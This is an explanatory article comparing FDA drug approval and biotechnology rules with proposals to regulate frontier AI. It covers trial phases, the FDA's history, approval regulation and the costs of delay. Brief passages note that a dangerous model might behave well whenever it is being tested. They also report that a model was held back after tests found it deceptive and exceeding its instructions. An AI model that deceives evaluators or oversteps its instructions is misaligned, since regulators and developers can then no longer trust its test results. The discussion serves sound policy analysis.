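# Biotechnology regulation as a model for governing frontier AI

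## How medicines and biological research are regulated

Biotechnology regulation comprises the laws, official guidance and professional customs that govern what people may do with living organisms and what medicines they may sell. Since about 2016, scholars, campaigners, legislators and some AI executives have proposed it as a model for governing advanced artificial intelligence. They usually mean the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines and high-risk medical devices in the United States. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), advocates of stronger AI rules invoke the FDA more often than any other model.

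The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. This definition is relative, so a model stops being frontier when rivals overtake it, even though the model hasn't changed. A model is the trained program, and a system such as ChatGPT is a product built around a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list four traits that frontier systems usually have. They serve many purposes. They cost more to research and develop than other AI. They have dual-use capabilities, which can help a poisoner as well as a chemist. They also carry systemic risk, which comes from changes to a whole economy or society rather than from any single misuse. A frontier model's developer is the company that trains it, not the many firms that build products on it.

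### Three regimes under one name

Someone who wants AI regulated "like biotechnology" may mean the approval of medicines, the containment of dangerous research or the control of genetically modified organisms. A separate body of law covers each, and these laws apply at different stages.

The main control on medicines comes before a new drug is first sold, when the company must test it and a regulator must review the results and approve it. The risk comes from the drug itself and falls mainly on the patients who take it.

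Research on dangerous microbes can do harm long before any product exists, because a pathogen can escape from the laboratory and infect people who never agreed to take part in the research. The rules therefore apply to the research itself. Before starting work on an organism, a laboratory must have safeguards that match the organism's danger. These safeguards are grouped into graded containment levels, such as today's biosafety levels. The rules for genetic engineering go back to a 1975 meeting of scientists at Asilomar, California.

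The law on genetically modified organisms covers crops, animals and microbes that someone wants to release deliberately. Regulators assess whether the organism will spread, harm other species or make food unsafe. The European Union has long required a review whenever genetic modification is used, whereas the US agencies that divide this work look mainly at the traits of the finished product.

AI rules modelled on medicines law could let a regulator block a model's release. Rules modelled on biological containment could set out how developers must secure a model during training and testing. Rules modelled on the law on modified organisms could require a review of what happens once copies of a model have spread and cannot be recalled.

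### One drug's path to the market

A company developing a new drug first looks for toxic effects without involving people, and for decades that meant animal tests. Congress removed the statutory requirement for them in 2022, as reported in Fierce Biotech's *House passes bill directing FDA to update animal testing rules*. In September 2026, the FDA announced a rule to bring its own regulations into line with that change. Under the rule, evidence from human cells, computer models or organs-on-chips (small devices that imitate an organ) can support a first trial in people. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The FDA said it would withdraw the rule and start a slower procedure if it received significant objections.

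Next the company applies for Investigational New Drug status, which it needs before it can begin human trials. According to *Step 3*, a page in FDA's guide for patients, the application includes toxicity data, manufacturing details, the plan of each study and the results of any earlier research in people. An FDA team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to respond. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, the investigators are unqualified, the information for volunteers is misleading, or the application leaves the risks unclear. Holds are rare, and more often the team sends comments and the trial goes ahead.

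Trials then run in phases, for which the same guide gives typical figures.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | What dose the body tolerates; acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More on side effects; early signs of benefit; how to design Phase 3 | About 33% |
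| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits the patients it is for; rarer and slower side effects | 25 to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety in wider use | |

At these rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 pass Phase 3. The sequence limits how many people are exposed to a drug while little is known about it. A few dozen people take it first, then hundreds, then thousands. The company must report serious side effects and new study plans during the trials, so the regulator sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

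If the results look good, the company files a New Drug Application. According to FDA's *Step 4*, the application must include reports of every study, including those from abroad, along with the proposed label and any evidence that people might abuse the drug. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is fit for review, and the review itself takes six to ten months. Each specialist examines one part of the application. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for fabricated, altered or withheld data. Others visit the factory, because the company has to show that it will sell the same product it tested. In difficult cases the agency can consult a committee of outside experts, whose advice it usually follows but doesn't have to. A senior official then decides whether to approve the drug. If it is not yet ready for approval, the company receives a "complete response letter" that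 explains what is wrong, and it can run more studies, ask for a hearing or give up.

All drugs have side effects, and an older FDA summary of drug review defines a safe drug as one whose benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Reviewers judge a drug for a stated use, so one that poisons healthy cells may be considered safe for treating cancer but would not be for treating headaches.

The FDA has a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious illnesses with no satisfactory treatment. It can rely on a surrogate endpoint, which is a substitute for the outcome that matters and can be measured sooner. For example, researchers can measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood instead of waiting years to measure survival. The leukaemia drug Gleevec received accelerated approval after three Phase 2 studies showed that it reduced cancerous cells in the bone marrow.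 Companies have to continue their studies after a drug goes on sale, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those studies fail to confirm the benefit.

Even an ordinary Phase 3 trial can miss a rare harm, so the FDA keeps collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale, a process called post-market surveillance. It gathers reports of adverse events, monitors medical databases, orders further trials, revises labels and can take a drug off the market. The AI Now Institute judges the agency much weaker at this stage than before approval, because a company already selling its product no longer needs permission. Carpenter and Ezell give a reason to think the agency keeps some leverage. Newer drugs earn more than older ones, partly because of patents, and a company that will soon submit another application has reason to stay on good terms with the FDA's reviewers.

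### How the FDA gained its powers

Vaccines and serums were the first medicines for which Congress required advance permission. In 1901, thirteen children in St Louis died after doctors treated them with a diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. The Biologics Control Act of 1902 required makers of these products to hold a federal licence and admit inspectors. The Act did not cover ordinary drugs, and the FDA took over administering it only in 1972.

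Ordinary drugs remained largely unregulated. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, by Emilia Javorsky, retells the history of this period as a parable for AI. Javorsky is a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In her account, a showman named Clark Stanley was selling "snake oil" at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, meanwhile studied what additives did to people. From 1902 he tested preservatives such as formaldehyde on volunteers, who became known as the "poison squad", and he took his findings to journalists and women's clubs. Wiley concluded that manufacturers should have to prove their products safe. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require this. It set rules for labels and put his bureau, the forerunner of the FDA, in charge of enforcing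 them, but the bureau could act only against goods already on sale. In 1916 the bureau found that Stanley's liniment was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley accepted a fine of $20.

A mass poisoning in 1937 exposed the weakness of the 1906 act. A manufacturer dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. Basic tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required them. The FDA could seize the stock only because "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. A year later Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The act did not require the FDA's explicit approval, and companies could ordinarily begin sales if the agency raised no objection within 60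 days.

Thalidomide tested that arrangement. A German company had sold the drug since 1957 as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey received the American application in 1960, during her first month at the FDA. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug. Representatives of the American licensee visited dozens of times to try to change her mind. By 1961 reports of severe birth defects were coming in from Europe, where mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy. Javorsky cites an estimate that at least 10,000 children were born with these defects.

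Congress responded to the thalidomide scandal with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the agency's explicit approval. The amendments also required informed consent from trial participants, reports of adverse effects and manufacturing standards. These changes were only loosely related to the scandal, because thalidomide's problem was safety and Kelsey had already kept it off the American market using powers the agency had held since 1938. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and public alarm over thalidomide got a bill passed that was already under way.

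According to Javorsky, scandal turns science into policy, but drug regulation also depended on how far the science had advanced. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology and experimental method, and that the agency's idea of phased trials owed much to cancer researchers, above all at the National Cancer Institute. Congress could hardly have required controlled trials in 1906, when the methods barely existed; the famous randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis dates from 1948. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, cited by the AI Now Institute, argues that regulation also advanced the science, because nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Legislators who want an AI equivalent of the 1962 act have to decide whether the science of testing AI models is closer to where pharmacology stood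 in 1962 or in 1906.

The standard set in 1962 has changed over time. The statute requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which experts could fairly conclude that a drug has the effect its label claims, as quoted in Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). It doesn't require comparison with rival drugs, so Javorsky overstates the law when she writes that a new medicine must match or beat the current standard of care. For decades the FDA interpreted the statute as requiring at least two trials, the second to guard against a fluke in the first. The agency began to accept single trials more often in the 1990s, and in 1997 Congress expressly allowed one trial together with confirmatory evidence.

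The FDA now often approves new drugs on the basis of a single trial. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs were cleared on one study over the previous five years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one trial would become the default. Both have since left the agency. According to Mondaq, the FDA's later draft guidance treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine path but does not call it the default. The agency that AI campaigners cite as a model is still debating how much evidence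 to require.

### Why biology and not nuclear power

In 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, an opinion piece by Javorsky that Gizmodo published that year, argues that biology is the better model because early rules protect a technology from the backlash that follows a catastrophe. In her account, the public first knew nuclear technology as a bomb produced by an arms race, and then through the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fear and heavy regulation followed, and the world lost much of the benefit of an energy source that she describes as more than 600 times safer than oil, measured by human deaths. In biology, by contrast, the Cold War rivals agreed to renounce biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. Regulations,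 ethics and professional norms then limited the pace of research, and the industry still produced mRNA vaccines in record time during the COVID-19 pandemic.

This is one advocate's reading, and the history supports it only in part. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a vast secret weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to detect. Some thirty countries run nuclear power stations today, so public fear limited the technology without ending it. Medicine got its rules only after the children of St Louis and the victims of Elixir Sulfanilamide had died. The drug laws may show that an industry can recover from a catastrophe and prosper under the regulation that follows, which is a weaker claim than Javorsky's and probably easier to defend.

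Afina and Lewis (2023) raise a different objection to the nuclear parallel. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, they argue that describing AI as an existential threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the discussion of how to regulate it. This is a reason to drop the nuclear model, but it does not by itself justify using the FDA as a model instead.

A better reason for looking to medicine is that a drug's effects, like an AI model's, are hard to predict fully from its design. *An FDA for Algorithms*, by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, likens complex drugs to black-box algorithms, whose workings are hidden from outside view, in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes. Engineers can calculate a good deal about a reactor from its design, but chemists cannot tell from a molecule's structure alone everything it will do in a human liver, and developers are in a similar position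 with a newly trained model. Drug regulators therefore require tests and withhold permission until they have seen the results. Their task is easier because each drug comes to them with a stated use. For this reason, the AI Now Institute finds the FDA's approach easiest to apply to particular AI products and much harder to apply to the general-purpose models beneath them, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance.

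## Approval before release

People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually mean the way the FDA regulates new medicines, not everything the agency does. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. They define it as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. With food, the agency mostly carries out inspections, and companies don't generally need its permission before they sell something new. Carpenter (2024) gives this example in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the paper he later wrote with Ezell.

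Without test data, a regulator would be guessing about whether to approve a product. It also needs the power to refuse approval, because otherwise it would have little power over a company that ran the required tests badly. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA can set rules for clinical trials largely because companies need good results to win its approval. They add that the agency's decision costs companies little compared with the experiments that come before it.

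A regulator can block a product before it is finished. The FDA can place a clinical hold on a trial before any volunteer takes the drug, and an AI regulator could similarly refuse to let a company train a model.

### Rules that stop short of approval

Governments have other ways to control AI, and several of them involve testing.

| Type of rule | What the developer must do | Can a regulator refuse a model before release? |
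|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government that the company or model exists | No |
| Reporting duty | Send in test results or reports of incidents | No |
| Conformity assessment | Show that the product meets published standards | Usually not, if the product meets them |
| Licence for the firm | Meet conditions on management, security or staff | Not model by model, though it can withdraw the licence |
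| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | No |
| Approval | Run the required tests and obtain permission | Yes |

A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to send the government the results of certain safety tests, but it gave officials no power to forbid a release if the results were bad. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act goes further. As Libnanews' *AI* explains, Article 55 requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest systemic risk to evaluate them by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them fail. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents, but they do not need a regulator's permission to release a model.

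Conformity assessment is the process most like approval, because it also takes place before sale. The AI Act requires it for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. For most of these uses, the company checks its own product against the standards and signs a declaration. Even when an outside body does the checking, the standards are public, and a company that meets them can expect to be allowed to sell its product. A drug reviewer has more discretion, because she weighs the evidence on each drug and can ask for another trial if she finds that evidence weak.

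Many people in the American debate say "licensing" when they mean approval, though a licence may apply to a company rather than to each of its models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, describes a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would have made licences depend on a developer's programmes for managing risk and testing models before deployment. A developer with good programmes could presumably release several models under one licence. A drug company has to apply for approval of each new drug, even if it has a good record.

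Liability works through the courts, after someone has suffered harm. Libertarian critics of AI licensing have argued that liability, self-regulation and general duties of care might together be enough. Carpenter and Ezell do not dismiss this, but they point out that medicine has both approval and liability, so an argument for liability is not by itself an argument against approval.

### The burden of proof

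A veto matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. The burden of proof determines who loses in that case. For American medicines, the government bore that burden under the 1906 act, and the company has borne it since 1962.

Thalidomide shows how much can depend on this rule. Frances Kelsey did not know that the drug caused birth defects when she first refused the application. She could refuse it because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. *Certified Safe* reports 17 affected births in the United States, compared with thousands in countries that had allowed sales. Some of the mothers had taken samples that the American licensee gave to doctors for trials, over which the FDA then had little control.

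In the United States, companies largely test their own frontier AI models and decide when to release them, as Financial Express notes. The burden of proof therefore falls mostly on those who think a model is dangerous, and they have to make their case after the model is public. Requiring approval before release would shift that burden to the developer. It would not settle how strong the evidence must be, since a regulator could demand near-certainty or accept a modest chance of harm under the same rule.

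*Certified Safe* suggests that any regulator with the power to recall products also has, in practice, the power to approve their release. The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 is evidence against this. It let officials seize bad medicines, but they had to build a case against each one while the public kept buying it. The power to recall comes close to the power to approve only if the regulator can use it without first proving harm.

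### Why a veto makes companies test more

A regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the company would set for itself. Carpenter and Ezell conclude from this, and from mathematical models by Carpenter and Ting (2007) and by Henry and Ottaviani (2019), that companies under approval regulation test more than they otherwise would. In the Carpenter and Ting model, the company starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but both see every experiment. Real companies sometimes hold trial records that the regulator does not, though the authors think the simplification captures much of how approval works.

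In an example with invented numbers, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The company gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 2 from releasing a dangerous one, through lawsuits and lost customers. If *p* is the chance of danger, the company's expected gain from a release is (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 1 − 3*p*. This is positive whenever *p* is below one third, so the company would release the model.

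Society also gains 1 from a safe model, but it loses 50 from a dangerous one. Its loss is larger than the company's because most of the victims are neither customers nor shareholders. Society's expected gain from release is (1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 1 − 51*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below about 2%. When *p* is 10%, the company wants to release the model, but society would be better off waiting.

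Suppose safe models pass a test 95% of the time and dangerous models pass it 30% of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe.

| Evidence before release | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Chance that a released model is dangerous | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% | −4,100 |
| One pass | 855 | 30 | 3.4% | −645 |
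| Two independent passes | 812 | 9 | 1.1% | +362 |

One pass is not enough, because 3.4% is still above society's limit of 2%. A regulator acting for society would require two.

The company would test less if it could choose. One test would catch some models that would have lost it money, raising its expected profit on each model from 0.70 to about 0.80 before the cost of the test. If the test costs 0.15 in staff time and lost sales, the company will do better to release the model untested. A second test would be worth nothing to the company even if it were free. A model that passed the first test and failed the second would have a 32.9% chance of being dangerous, just under the company's limit, so the company would release it whatever the second test showed.

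With a veto, the company pays for both tests because it can't sell the model otherwise. At 0.15 per test, it still expects to make about 0.51 on each model. If each test cost more than about 0.42, it would abandon the project, even though the model was probably safe. The two-pass rule also keeps 88 of the 900 safe models off the market. Opponents of approval object mainly to losses like these and to those caused by delay.

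All this assumes that the two tests are independent. If both tests miss the same flaw, or if a dangerous model behaves well whenever someone is testing it, the chance that the model is dangerous stays near 3.4% after the second pass. The example also assumes that the 10% and the two pass rates are known. Drug regulators can estimate such figures from decades of data, but an AI regulator would have to start with little more than judgement.

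Liability could in principle replace the veto. If courts made the company pay the full 50 for a dangerous release, the highest risk it would accept would fall to society's 2%, and it would have its own reason to test twice. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damage uncompensated.

Drug companies' behaviour after approval gives the theory some support. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises, about 31%. Some of the studies may have needed more time. Still, companies had finished the trials they needed for approval and were much slower with the ones they had promised to do afterwards.

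Evidence from AI companies is thinner and mixed. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed up a model's tests to meet a launch date. But in autumn 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, OpenAI held back a new model after tests found that it was deceptive and exceeded the limits of its instructions. Developers sometimes stop when their own results are bad enough, as the company in the example would stop above 33%. But OpenAI set that threshold itself, and no American regulator had to agree to it.

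Developers might also behave better if they expect to apply for approval again, as companies seem to in medicine. *Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, so a company that misled its regulator would soon have to ask the same officials for another approval.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Andrew Tutt proposed his "FDA for algorithms" before most people had heard of large language models, and the idea reached Congress in 2023. That May, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, told a Senate hearing that he favoured an FDA-like regime that "evaluates large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit", as quoted by Carpenter and Ezell. Under such a regime, developers could presumably train a model and try it on a small group without permission. Balancing risks and benefit also implies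 that a model could be approved despite some risk if it did enough good, as a cancer drug can. In the quoted phrase, Marcus does not specify what tests a developer would have to run.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the same hearing in 2023 and supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment. A month earlier, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had told another Senate committee that the country needed a licensing regime and guarantees of security before companies deployed their models. At least one leading developer was therefore asking for something close to approval, although neither man had set out a procedure for it.

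Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop developed the comparison with the FDA in *Safe Before Sale*, published in December 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Carpenter reads it as an explicit proposal to license foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Carpenter and Ezell cite it on a problem that drug regulators rarely face in this form. A business that adapts a foundation model or adds its own safeguards can change how dangerous the model is, so a regulator may want to approve what that business does as well as what the developer does. Such businesses often lack the expertise and model access needed for serious testing. *Certified Safe* called Stein and Dunlop's work the most intensive treatment of the subject to date, but objected that it neither assessed whether approval would work for AI nor described a regime in detail.

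*Certified Safe* set out a detailed approval procedure in 2024, based mainly on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs, and only partly on that of the FDA. It described a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would oversee any model whose developer planned to use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train it. The number of these operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, is a rough measure of a model's scale. No model had reached that threshold at the time. A project above it would pass through five phases, and the agency could stop it at the end of each.

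In the first phase, ideation, the company would discuss its design with the agency and report how much computing it planned to use. It would then apply for permission to train, describing the model and its training data, giving a timetable, and showing that its safety measures and data centres were adequate. The company would also have to predict the model's abilities at several points during training. If it overestimated them, it would pay for unnecessary safeguards, and if it underestimated them, the agency might halt the training. A board of officials and independent experts would check these claims before training could begin.

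During training, the company and the agency would draw up a list of requirements for release and plan experiments to test each one. The company would run the experiments once training ended, and the agency would verify them. A model that met every requirement would receive a "deployment card" stating where and how the company could use it. After release, the company would have to maintain its safety and security measures, and the agency could recall the model if new dangers appeared.

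The plan begins before training largely because a trained model can be stolen. The model is in effect a computer file, and someone who steals it has what the company spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Approval at the point of sale would not protect the public from a model that thieves had already copied. The risk of theft is one of the larger differences from medicine, since, as Carpenter and Ezell note, a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use it.

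*Certified Safe* acknowledges that the list of requirements is a weak point. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of what a frontier model must not do, or how to design experiments that would show a model meets each requirement. The paper offers aviation as an encouraging example, since American commercial airlines had suffered only two deaths since 2010 while operating more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, which killed 346 people in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

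Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern machine learning, and he has warned about its dangers since he left Google in 2023. He took up the idea again in October 2026, just after attending a closed briefing for US senators. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he agreed at the briefing with a suggestion that companies should have to prove AI products safe before release. On 6 October, he said on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions that companies should have to convince a federal regulator first. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying that drug companies do "about $1 billion worth of work" to satisfy the FDA, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI".

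The billion-dollar figure is rough, because estimates of a new drug's cost vary widely and often include the cost of failed drugs. It would be a large sum even for frontier AI. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the most capable models cost more than a hundred million dollars to train, and projected the first billion-dollar model by 2027. If Hinton meant the comparison literally, developers might spend as much on proving a model safe as on making it.

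Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian that companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm before it is released", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* dates the interview to 3 November. He described the industry's preferred approach as releasing products and facing lawsuits later, and compared it to what happened with thalidomide.

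The thalidomide case supports his position on the burden of proof, because most of the damage occurred where companies could sell the drug without satisfying a reviewer like Kelsey. His demand for statistical evidence is harder to meet. A drug trial counts outcomes among hundreds or thousands of patients, but nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened. Hinton has put the chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20%, but Financial Express reports that he acknowledges this is a personal estimate, not the result of statistical analysis. A regulator could gather good statistics on narrower questions, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. Officials would then have to infer the risk of rarer and much worse events from those numbers.

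Weighing good against harm, as Marcus and Hinton favour, could also lead to different decisions from the fixed list of requirements in *Certified Safe*. A regulator using their approach might approve a model that speeds up cancer research but also makes it slightly easier to build a biological weapon. Under *Certified Safe*, that model would stay unreleased if it failed a requirement on biological weapons, however useful it was to oncologists.

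### What approval needs in order to work

Approval works in medicine partly because of conditions in the drug industry that advocates of approval for AI seldom mention. Carpenter and Ezell list six of them.

- The regulator must be able to say what it is approving, which in medicine is usually a molecule in a category that the law defines.
- It must know which companies do the regulated work, as it does in medicine because drug development is expensive and companies come forward to claim patents.
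- Tests must exist that can identify and measure the risks, as they do for liver damage from drugs.
- Once the rules require a test, the regulator must be able to see whether the company has carried it out.
- It must be able to notice when someone develops or sells a product without permission, a task made easier in medicine because insurers pay only for recognised treatments.
- The industry must have a manageable number of companies, and professions such as medicine must help to maintain the standards.

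Carpenter and Ezell judge that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, mainly because rules on testing and release would be hard to enforce and because AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks on which drug approval relies. But they say their argument is not an "impossibility result", meaning a proof that approval cannot work for AI. Even if the conditions are absent today, policy or changes in the industry may bring them about later.

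In medicine, regulation helped to create some of the conditions that approval before release depends on. Regulated companies often have to set up departments to deal with the regulator, and these departments' records make the companies easier to observe. The AI industry is hard to see into partly because nobody has regulated it in this way. Carpenter and Ezell therefore look to lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, as a source of experience. Carpenter had argued in his draft that governments could try parts of approval regulation without committing to a whole FDA, and that AI rules might be easier to reverse than rules in other fields.

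*Certified Safe* is more hopeful about the present. It argues that frontier developers already work in stages that suit a series of approvals, and that so few companies can afford the largest models that a regulator could examine each one closely. But it allows that a first version might require approval only for release, and add approval for training when models become more attractive to thieves.

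Both approaches depend on having time to learn. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms might come before the lessons have been learned, and that a country might find it hard to recover from them. In American drug law, 56 years passed between the 1906 act and the 1962 amendments. Hinton told The Atlantic that he thought there were "a year or two before everything gets much worse", though he called this just a guess.

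## Costs of delay and of wrongful approval

A regulator that decides whether a product may go on sale can err by approving a harmful or useless one, or by refusing or delaying a good one. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, which Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, define for medicines as approving an ineffective therapy and rejecting an effective one. With a fixed amount of evidence, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. An agency that rejected every drug would never approve a bad one, but patients would get no new medicines.

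The harm from delaying a good drug is harder to see than the harm from approving a bad one. When an approved drug injures people, there are identifiable victims, a company to sue and officials to question. When an agency delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their relatives may never learn that a treatment existed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing approval for AI models, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is too cautious because nobody blames it for them. Occasionally, patients do know about the treatments they are waiting for. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS treatments, and in 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval. No patients campaign for a drug that a company abandons early because the trials would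 cost too much.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to measure these hidden losses. He counted the drugs introduced in the United States that contained a compound never marketed before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the 1962 amendments, he built a statistical model from data for 1948 to 1962. In the model, companies introduced more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors were growing, and fewer when many drugs were already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

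He then put a value on the missing drugs. From the prices and market shares of new drugs he estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. By this measure the law cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year in lost benefits, and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition. It also saved them money they would have wasted on drugs that didn't work, about $139 million a year on his most pessimistic assumptions about doctors, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing these drugs. He estimated that the net effect was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases.

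Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's findings in *Newsweek* in 1973, according to *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The profile describes the $300–400 million as the cost of preventable sickness and death, but in the 1973 paper the figure is an estimate of lost consumer surplus, which Peltzman reached without counting deaths.

How far to trust that estimate depends on whether doctors and patients before 1962 could tell good drugs from bad. If advertising had misled them, the amount they were willing to pay is a poor measure of what the drugs were worth. An early note in Reason predicted that the FDA's defenders would attack the study on this point. Peltzman had looked for signs of such mistakes and found that hospitals, which presumably knew more than ordinary buyers, ended up buying pre-1962 drugs just as readily. Expert committees in Illinois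 and California were no more likely to put post-1962 drugs on their lists for public reimbursement than earlier ones. But using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He discounted this result because it was not statistically significant by the usual standard and because the money wasted had fallen only in proportion to the benefits of new drugs. A defender of the law could reasonably give it more weight.

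The model also has a weakness, because its conclusion depends on a predicted recovery in new drug introductions, which had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman derived this prediction from 15 years of data. He supported it by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law. The American market gained 1.13 times as many new drugs as the British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Critics came to call this gap the "drug lag".

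The law also made each drug more expensive to develop, but how much more is uncertain. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of a new drug at $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times the cost in the early 1960s. Peltzman found that costs had already been rising by almost 15% a year before 1960, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, they would have risen about sevenfold between 1962 and 1976 even without the law. He attributed a doubling of development costs to the amendments.

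The study's largest limitation for AI policy is that it mostly concerns the requirement to prove that a drug works. Advocates of approval for AI mainly want proof of safety. American law already required that before 1962, and Frances Kelsey used the requirement to keep thalidomide off the market. Peltzman left safety to a longer study, and concluded there that including unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the law look worse. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) adds a comparison with "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. If that largely unregulated market works well, the FDA may not need to approve every use. But every drug in it has already passed a safety review for some other use, so it is poor evidence for selling drugs that nobody has reviewed.

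More recent evidence suggests that the gains from speed are greatest in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

### When approval goes wrong

The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, is a well-known example of wrongful approval. In a trial of about 8,000 patients reported the next year, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial against placebo showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

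The victims of a wrongful approval can be hard to identify. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so no doctor could tell which ones the painkiller Vioxx had caused. Thalidomide's effects were easier to notice because the birth defects were so unusual. If an AI model made fraud slightly more common, its victims would be hard to identify, as Vioxx's were.

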